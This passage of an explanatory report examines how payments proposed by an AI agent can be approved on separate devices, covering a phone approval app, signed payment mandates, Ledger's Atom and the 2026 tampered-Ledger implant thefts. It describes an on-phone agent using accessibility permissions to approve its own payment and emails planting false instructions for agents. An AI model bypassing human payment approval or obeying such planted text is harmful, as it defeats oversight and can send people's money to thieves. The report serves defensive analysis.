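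If the agent's computer relays the request and puts the supplier's address in it, the bookkeeper signs a text that names the supplier, and the service won't accept that signature as approval for a payment to the stranger. The agent also can't use a script to enroll its own key, because the service accepts only keys from genuine copies of the app. An accomplice with a real phone might still be able to enroll a key if the agent controlled the bookkeeper's account, so the firm should enroll the bookkeeper's phone before it gives the agent any access.

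Step 2 differs considerably between the two kinds of phone.

| What the service can verify | Android | iPhone |
|---|---|---|
| The app | It matches the version on Google Play | It is a genuine copy, as Apple distributed it |
| The operating system | Certified device, locked bootloader, unmodified system, recent security patches | Nothing |
| The key | It is in secure hardware and needs a fingerprint or face scan for every use | It is in secure hardware, but only the app vouches for the scan |
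| When it gets new evidence about the phone | With every approval | Only at enrollment |

A locked bootloader stops a phone from starting a modified version of Android. On an iPhone, the service has to assume that nobody has jailbroken it (removed Apple's restrictions).

The difference in the third row arises because keys from App Attest, the Apple service that proves an app is genuine, cannot require a face scan. Countersign therefore creates a second key that does require one, and signs that key's public half with the App Attest key. An uncompromised iPhone enforces the requirement, but the app, not the hardware, reports it to the remote service. An iPhone therefore gives the service less evidence than an Android phone does, but this doesn't make it easier to break into. For example, iOS doesn't let one app draw over another, whereas on Android Countersign has to block this itself.

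Breckenridge and colleagues classify Countersign as strong even against an owner who wants to delegate approvals. The Talisman is in the same class, but Countersign relies on more assumptions, mainly that the operating system is uncompromised at the moment of approval. Malware that takes over the kernel can show the owner one address while the app signs a text containing another.

Google's fresh evidence only partly closes this gap, because a phone checks its system just when it starts. An attacker who breaks in afterward stays undetected until the next restart. Restarting an Android phone before approving a large payment is therefore a simple precaution, though probably few people would keep doing it. On an iPhone, a break-in at any time after enrollment can go unnoticed.

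The service also depends on Google's and Apple's servers. Nobody can enroll during an outage, and on Android an outage could presumably delay approvals too. The prototype has no way to recover a lost key, so someone who loses their phone would have to enroll again. Re-enrollment needs as much protection as the first enrollment, or it becomes the easiest way for an attacker to get in.

Countersign's core took about 800 lines of code for the service and 150 for each app, so a company with an existing approval app could add most of this without much effort. Countersign doesn't show that the result would withstand a determined attack, or that people would read the text before they touch the sensor.

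### Signed mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

Countersign leaves the content of the text to the service. The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, is meant to standardize that content for purchases. Its central idea is the mandate, a signed record of what the user authorized. Kodathala and colleagues count the protocol among existing designs that ask for approval outside the agent's own channel and tie that approval to the details of the action. They also tested their attacks on it, among other systems.

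In the version Google launched, the mandate's contents depend on whether the user is there to approve the purchase. If they are, the merchant first signs the cart, including the price. The user then sees the final cart on what the specification calls a trusted device surface, and signs it with a key on their device. If the user will be absent, they sign an intent in advance that sets conditions such as what to buy, the highest acceptable price and an expiry date. The agent can then complete a purchase that meets those conditions.

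If a supplier signs a request for 500 USDC that includes its own address, an agent cannot copy the wrong address without invalidating the signature. A plain USDC transfer lacks this protection. However, a stranger can also sign a request, so somebody still has to know which signature belongs to the supplier. This is the same problem as knowing the supplier's address, although a business changes its identity less often than its wallet.

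When the user is present, their signature covers the purchase they saw, and it is as reliable as the screen they saw it on. On most phones, the operating system draws that screen, whatever the specification calls it. When the user is absent, the bookkeeper sees only the conditions. A mandate to "pay the supplier's invoice, up to 500 USDC" would still allow the payment to the stranger unless it named the address or another identity the payment service could check. Such a mandate is close to a spending limit, but the signature also shows which limit the bookkeeper agreed to.

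### A phone or a dedicated device

The phone's biggest advantage is that people already carry one. A firm that must order, configure and replace hardware wallets for several managers may put it off, and until then the agent's payments go through with weaker checks. A phone screen also has room for all 42 characters of an Ethereum address and a note that the firm has never paid that address, while the Talisman's screen has two lines.

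A phone runs far more software than a hardware wallet, and much of it handles messages and web pages from strangers. Ledger cites Google research showing that mobile zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before the maker can fix them, nearly doubled in 2025. The same research found that commercial spyware vendors had become the largest users of zero-days. Ledger has an interest in these figures because it sells hardware wallets, but they are consistent with the general view that targeted attacks on phones are a real business.

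Such attacks are expensive, so the right choice depends on the amount at stake. For a firm whose agent occasionally pays a 500 USDC invoice, a wrong address from the agent is much more likely than spyware on the bookkeeper's phone. An app like Countersign would be enough if someone compares the address. The three executives who approved Bybit's transfers controlled about $1.5 billion, enough to make almost any attack on their phones worth its cost. For sums like that, a separate device with less software on it is well worth carrying.

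A phone can also lose its separation from the computer without an attack. Many people forward their text messages to the computer or mirror the phone's screen on it. An agent on that computer may then be able to read a texted code or click "approve" in the mirrored window. Requiring a fingerprint on the phone prevents the agent from approving through the mirrored window but not from reading the code, so the firm should also turn off approval by text message.

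### When the agent runs on the phone itself

The separation disappears if the agent runs on the phone. Agents on Android commonly operate other apps through accessibility services, which exist to help people with disabilities. Breckenridge and colleagues note that an app with accessibility permission can tap, swipe, type and read the text in any other app's window.

An agent with that permission could pay the stranger and then approve the payment itself, either by tapping the button in an ordinary approval app or by copying a code from a text message or an authenticator app. Kodathala and colleagues say that a passkey on the agent's own host is not independent of the agent, even though it would count as a second factor for a human login.

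A fingerprint requirement still helps, because accessibility services can't supply a fingerprint. Countersign should therefore withstand an agent that is an ordinary app on an unmodified phone. But the agent can read the approval screen, and it may control the email or document in which the bookkeeper looks up the supplier's address. It might also open the approval app just as the bookkeeper reaches for the sensor to unlock something else. Protected Confirmation's one-second pause would have helped prevent this. However, its prompt, the safest phone screen Google offered, might not have been available while an accessibility service was running, which is when it was most needed.

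Google has been making Android's accessibility permission harder to abuse. Its 2026 security paper describes how scammers talk victims into granting the permission to a malicious app, which then takes over the phone. Android 16 blocks users from granting it during a call with an unknown number. Help Net Security's *Android pushes new scam, theft, and AI protections in 2026 update wave* (2026) reports that Android 17 devices will also warn users when an app misuses the permission to draw over other apps, with the new protections due in the second half of the year. These measures target apps that trick the user. They help less with an agent that the owner installed on purpose and gave the permission because it needs it to do its job.

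For now, it is practical to approve transactions on a different device from the one the agent runs on. An old phone with only the approval app on it would do, as long as it still receives security updates.

### Ledger Atom

The Atom, the phone-like device that Ledger announced along with Agent Intent, is supposed to keep the agent and the approval apart without a second device. It isn't due until summer 2027, so everything known about how it works comes from Ledger's own description.

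According to Ledger, the Atom has two operating systems. Standard Mode runs everyday apps on the open-source version of Android. Secure Mode runs Ledger OS, the company's own system, on a secure element. An FPGA, a chip whose circuits the maker can configure after production, switches modes automatically, and a bar at the top of the screen shows which mode is active. Ledger says Android apps will be unable to see or interfere with anything in Secure Mode, where the hardware cuts power to the cameras and microphone. The device will also have sensors to detect tampering.

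The Atom will come with the OpenClaw agent framework preinstalled. An OpenClaw agent in Standard Mode could prepare the 500 USDC payment, and the Atom would then switch to Secure Mode and show the stranger's address for approval. If the separation works as described, an agent with accessibility access on the Android side could not read that screen or press its buttons. This would restore much of what Protected Confirmation offered, using hardware that Ledger controls instead of relying on dozens of phone makers.

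The announcement doesn't explain what prevents an app from imitating the bar. An Android app that fills the whole screen might be able to draw a convincing copy of Secure Mode, including the bar. The app could not get a payment signed that way, because it would have no access to the key, but it could ask the owner for a PIN or recovery phrase. An owner who is used to the device changing modes by itself may not find the request strange. Independent testers should check early on whether Android can draw in that part of the screen.

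The Atom also lacks part of the phone's main advantage. It will cost $899, and Ledger's chief executive, Pascal Gauthier, says it isn't meant to replace the owner's main phone, according to The Paypers. A buyer would therefore carry it as well as their main phone. Its advantage over a Ledger Stax is that the buyer could start and approve a payment on the same device.

That convenience makes comparing addresses harder. With a Stax, the bookkeeper can hold the device next to a contract on a computer the agent doesn't control. On the Atom, the contract would be in an Android app, possibly one the agent can edit, and it would presumably disappear when Secure Mode takes over the screen. The bookkeeper would do better to keep the supplier's address on paper.

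## Tampered Ledger wallets

On October 9, 2026, owners of Ledger wallets in Southeast Asia began reporting that their funds were gone. Hundreds of wallets on the Bitcoin, Ethereum and Tron networks lost money at the same time, according to Tom's Hardware's *After a $93 million crypto hardware-wallet supply chain attack, Ledger to review*. The owners had not approved the transfers, and no AI agent had proposed them. Criminals had hidden extra electronics inside genuine Ledger devices before the owners bought them.

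If the firm in the example had bought one of these devices, comparing the supplier's address with the one on the screen would not have helped, because the thieves could sign without the device.

### What the implants captured

Ledger's security team, the Donjon, confirmed that the implant captures the 24-word recovery phrase during setup and sends it over the mobile phone network, as The Block's *Ledger confirms hardware implant in CryptoBilis reseller units as MediaMarkt suspends sales* (2026) reports. A passphrase, an additional secret that some owners use to protect their recovery phrase, doesn't help because a tampered device can capture both, according to Coin Insider's *Ledger Warns Berlin Wallet Buyers as Hardware Tampering Probe Expands*.

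The most detailed early description came from Mark Karpelès, the former head of the failed exchange Mt. Gox, who says he bought a tampered Ledger in Malaysia. His photos, described in Help Net Security's *Hidden implant in Ledger hardware wallets linked to $93M theft* (2026), appear to show a small circuit board where the display's padding should be. Hardware researcher Joe Grand had already taken apart an earlier implant from a Nano X. His *Reverse Engineering a Ledger Nano X Hardware Implant* (2026) explains how it monitored the data going to the display, recognized the letters of the recovery words and transmitted them.

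The implant didn't have to break into the secure element, because a new wallet has to show its owner the recovery phrase once, and the words then travel from a chip to the display as ordinary data. Grand (on the Nano X) and the researcher hhj4ck (on the Stax) both contradict Breckenridge and colleagues on which chip drives the screen. The disagreement hardly matters for this attack, because the data can be read on its way to the display in either design.

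The thieves also waited before taking the funds. Exame's *Golpista perde R$ 24 milhões após sofrer ataque hacker na sua carteira* (2026) relays a finding by the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis about one victim, himself a scammer. He moved his takings to three Ledger addresses on September 22, and the thieves emptied all three on October 9. They probably waited because the first thefts would warn other owners of tampered devices.

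### Losses, victims and open questions

Ledger has not confirmed how much the thieves took or how many people they robbed. Early estimates by blockchain researchers ranged from $86 million to $93 million. The financial company Galaxy Digital put the total at more than $90 million across hundreds of addresses, according to The Paypers. The analytics firm Bitquery counts about $102 million from 335 wallets in Southeast Asia, according to The Block's *Ledger expands hardware hack investigation to Germany, UAE as new cases emerge* (2026).

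The number of victims is uncertain. The 335 wallets probably belonged to fewer than 335 people, since the scammer alone accounts for three addresses and about $4.8 million. Researchers may also have missed some thefts. Official counts are much smaller. Singapore's police had received reports of at least two cases since September 10, with losses of 3.5 million Singapore dollars, according to AsiaOne's *Compromised Ledger crypto wallets lead to 2 Singapore users losing $3.5m* (2026).

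The main dispute is about where the tampering happened. Ledger says the criminals bought genuine devices, added the hardware and put them back on the market through resellers. It first linked all confirmed thefts to CryptoBilis, an authorized reseller based in Malaysia. But in *Who Is Planting Backdoors in Ledger Crypto Wallets?*, Zetter (2026) interviewed a customer, Johannes, who said he had found implants in two devices from different MediaMarkt stores in Germany. Ledger had suggested that resellers might be restocking returned devices. Johannes suspected Ledger's own supply chain, because a store employee had told him that returns go back to Ledger.

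On November 18, Ledger said that it had identified tampered devices in Berlin and was investigating two reported in Dubai. It called these cases "the same incident" as the one in Southeast Asia. A single bad shop therefore can't be the source of all of them, but this doesn't show that anyone tampered with devices at Ledger. The company still reports no confirmed case involving a device bought on its own website.

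Nobody has publicly identified the criminals. *Crypto devices built to foil hackers may have come with spies inside* (Ghosh, Melin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ledger blames a "highly organized criminal group". The founder of CryptoBilis says he sold the company in March, prompting speculation that the buyers wanted it for the scheme, but investigators haven't confirmed that.

The number of tampered devices still in use is also unclear. Johannes lost no money, so an implant can sit in a device without its owner noticing. However, Protos' *Ledger spyware scare spreads beyond Southeast Asia* reports that dozens of worried owners opened their devices and that Karpelès told them the devices were clean.

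Grand warned Ledger in March about implants in several Nano X devices. The devices came from unauthorized online sellers, so Ledger's usual advice to buy from authorized sellers still looked sound. Zetter writes that the criminals now appear to target authorized sellers because customers trust them.

### Why the Genuine Check passed

Karpelès says that his tampered device passed Ledger's Genuine Check. In outline, such a check works like this:

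1. Ledger's server sends the device a fresh challenge.
2. The secure element signs it with a key that it received at the factory.
3. The server verifies the signature.

The tampered device passed the check because its secure element was genuine. The implant sat outside that chip, and the signature does not cover the case, the battery, the wires to the screen or the buttons. A hidden circuit could close a button's contact and send the chip the same signal as a finger press, though nobody has reported that the October implants did this.

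The check does catch some fakes. According to crypto.news, a Nano S Plus that a researcher bought from a Chinese marketplace failed it, and the researcher found altered circuitry inside. The sellers had included a QR code that led to a fraudulent version of Ledger's app, so that buyers would not use the real one.

A payment service that relies on attestation has the same limitation. It can verify that a genuine Ledger chip signed the approval, but it can't tell whether someone added a circuit between that chip and the bookkeeper.

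Requiring a second signature from the endorsement key that Breckenridge and colleagues describe would have stopped thieves who had only the recovery phrase. That key never appears on the screen, so an implant that reads the display can't capture it.

### A stolen phrase and a false screen

Ledger says the implant does not alter transactions or signatures. Ledger has an obvious interest in saying so, but the descriptions by Karpelès and Grand also fit an implant that only reads the screen, without changing what it shows. No published evidence suggests that an owner saw a false address.

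A Ledger with a listening implant still shows the true recipient of the firm's 500 USDC payment. Weeks later, the thieves rebuild the key on another machine and take the whole balance.

If the screen were falsified, the bookkeeper would see the supplier's address while the chip signed a payment to the stranger. The attacker would have to replace the text before it reached the display and also get the wrong payment to the device, for instance through a compromised agent. They could steal only through transactions that somebody approves, and the first missing payment might expose them.

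If the recovery phrase has been stolen, the owner has to move the money to a new wallet with a new phrase, because restoring the old phrase on a clean device leaves the thieves with a working key. A new phrase doesn't protect against a false screen if the owner keeps using the same device. A second device that decodes the same transaction on its own screen could reveal the difference.

### Flaws in the chips and boards

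Researchers have also found weaknesses in devices' original parts, which an attacker could exploit without adding an implant. In September 2024, Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, a flaw in the chipmaker Infineon's cryptographic software, which many YubiKeys used. Chips running this software gave off faint electromagnetic signals that depended on secret values in the calculation.

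To exploit EUCLEAK, an attacker has to get hold of the YubiKey, open it and measure it with equipment costing roughly €10,000. They may also need the owner's PIN or password. They can then copy a private key and use it to approve requests without anyone touching the YubiKey. They could also copy an attestation key and make a fake device pass as genuine. Yubico replaced the faulty code in firmware 5.7, but owners can't update the firmware on older YubiKeys, so they have to replace them or accept the risk.

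In March 2025 Ledger's Donjon reported a different weakness in the Trezor Safe 3, made by Ledger's main competitor. The Safe 3 has a secure element, but an ordinary microcontroller runs the wallet software and the screen. By taking the device apart and using specialized equipment, the Donjon could change the microcontroller's software, and the device would still pass the check that it was genuine. Like Ledger's check, Trezor's authenticated the secure element but not the microcontroller.

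Altered software of this kind could in principle show a false address or create a recovery phrase that the attacker already knows. The Donjon demonstrated this in a laboratory and did not report any thefts. Trezor said customers' funds were safe. An update can't fully repair a weakness in the chip, so a lasting fix requires different hardware. Trezor's Safe 5 uses a newer microcontroller with better protection against this type of attack.

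Criminals had already tampered with older Trezors in a similar way. Grand describes devices sold on a Russian marketplace in which someone had replaced the microcontroller. The altered devices gave each buyer one of a fixed number of prepared recovery phrases instead of a random one. The thieves already had these phrases, so the devices didn't need a radio.

Newer chips also have flaws. In June 2026 the Donjon and the chipmaker Tropic Square disclosed one in a secure chip of the Trezor Safe 7. Trezor said that even a complete attack on that chip alone would not reveal the PIN or give access to funds (Castro, 2026, *Ledger Donjon Discloses Vulnerability in Trezor TROPIC 01 Chip*). The Donjon also reported a laser attack on the card-shaped wallets of another competitor, Tangem. In *Our Response to Ledger Donjon's Latest Report*, Nilov objects for Tangem that the attacker needs the card, laser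 equipment and expert knowledge. That objection is fair for a wallet already in its owner's possession, but less reassuring if a criminal has the device before the owner does.

### What buyers and makers can do

Buying directly from the manufacturer is the simplest precaution, and the evidence so far supports it. Trezor is reducing its reseller network from January 2027 for similar reasons. But direct sales require the maker to collect addresses, which can leak. After a 2020 breach of Ledger's customer data, criminals mailed tampered devices to affected customers. A recent leak through a Trezor shipping provider affected about 67,000 customers. An unexpected replacement device in the mail is therefore suspicious, even if it looks official.

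Intact packaging is weak evidence that a wallet hasn't been tampered with. Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange, once advised buyers to check the cellophane after it found a Ledger with a USB stick hidden under the display, but Karpelès says his tampered device came in intact shrink wrap.

Karpelès considers opening the device the only reliable way to find the extra board. This is most useful before setup, because afterward the recovery phrase has already been stolen. But most owners wouldn't recognize an implant, and opening a device may damage it or destroy evidence. In October Ledger's chief technology officer referred owners to instructions for opening a device safely. By November Ledger was warning them not to open suspicious devices and offering X-ray inspections at its factory in Vierzon, France. An inspection is useful for someone with a large sum at stake, but a small firm in Kuala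 Lumpur would do better to buy another device.

Ledger says the Atom's tamper sensors will detect an opened enclosure or a removed display, even when the device is off, and that this will block implants like those found in October. Outsiders can't yet test these claims. If detected tampering made the Atom fail the Genuine Check, the check would cover more than the chip. A sealed case alone may not be enough. Grand mentioned the Nano Gen5's one-piece case as a way to make tampering evident, and Ledger has since identified a tampered Nano Gen5.

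A second device from another maker protects the money if the wallet requires signatures from both devices and each has its own recovery phrase. An implant in one device then gives a thief only half of what they need. The arrangement also protects against a mistake by one manufacturer. In summer 2026, thieves stole an estimated $130 million by exploiting a flaw in the Coldcard, a Bitcoin wallet made by the Canadian company Coinkite. Fortune (2026) traces the flaw to a 2021 software update that changed how the device generated recovery phrases. An owner whose bitcoin required signatures from both a Coldcard and a Ledger would not have lost it to the Coldcard flaw alone or to a tampered Ledger alone.

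The two devices should come from different sellers as well as different makers. CryptoBilis was also a reseller for Trezor and another maker, OneKey. Neither has reported tampered devices from the shop, but both have dropped it as a reseller. If the owner restores the same recovery phrase on both devices, the second adds no protection, because an implant in either one can steal the phrase.

Limiting how much a stolen key can move reduces the loss even if every other precaution fails. The firm could keep 2,000 USDC in the account that pays suppliers and the rest elsewhere, under a different recovery phrase. A daily limit in a smart contract would also slow the thieves down, as long as the stolen key can't change it. A limit in the wallet's software would not help, because the thieves would use their own software.

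### Physical attackers and remote ones

An attacker who needs physical access has to handle every device. EUCLEAK also requires getting a particular person's key and having time alone with it, so the attacker will probably choose someone rich or important. Planting false instructions in an email takes much less effort, because one message can go to thousands of agents at once and the attacker can easily try again the next day. Hardware approval helps against this kind of attack because a separate person still has to confirm each bad payment.

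The October thefts combined features of both. The criminals had to modify the devices one at a time, but once they had received the phrases by radio, they could empty hundreds of wallets on the same day from anywhere. They also didn't need to choose victims in advance. Bitquery's figures work out at about $300,000 per wallet, which would pay for a lot of careful work on each device.

A firm that uses an agent should have a person choose the seller of its hardware wallet. The agent might pick the cheapest listing and order a tampered wallet, and the firm would then rely on that wallet to catch the agent's mistakes.
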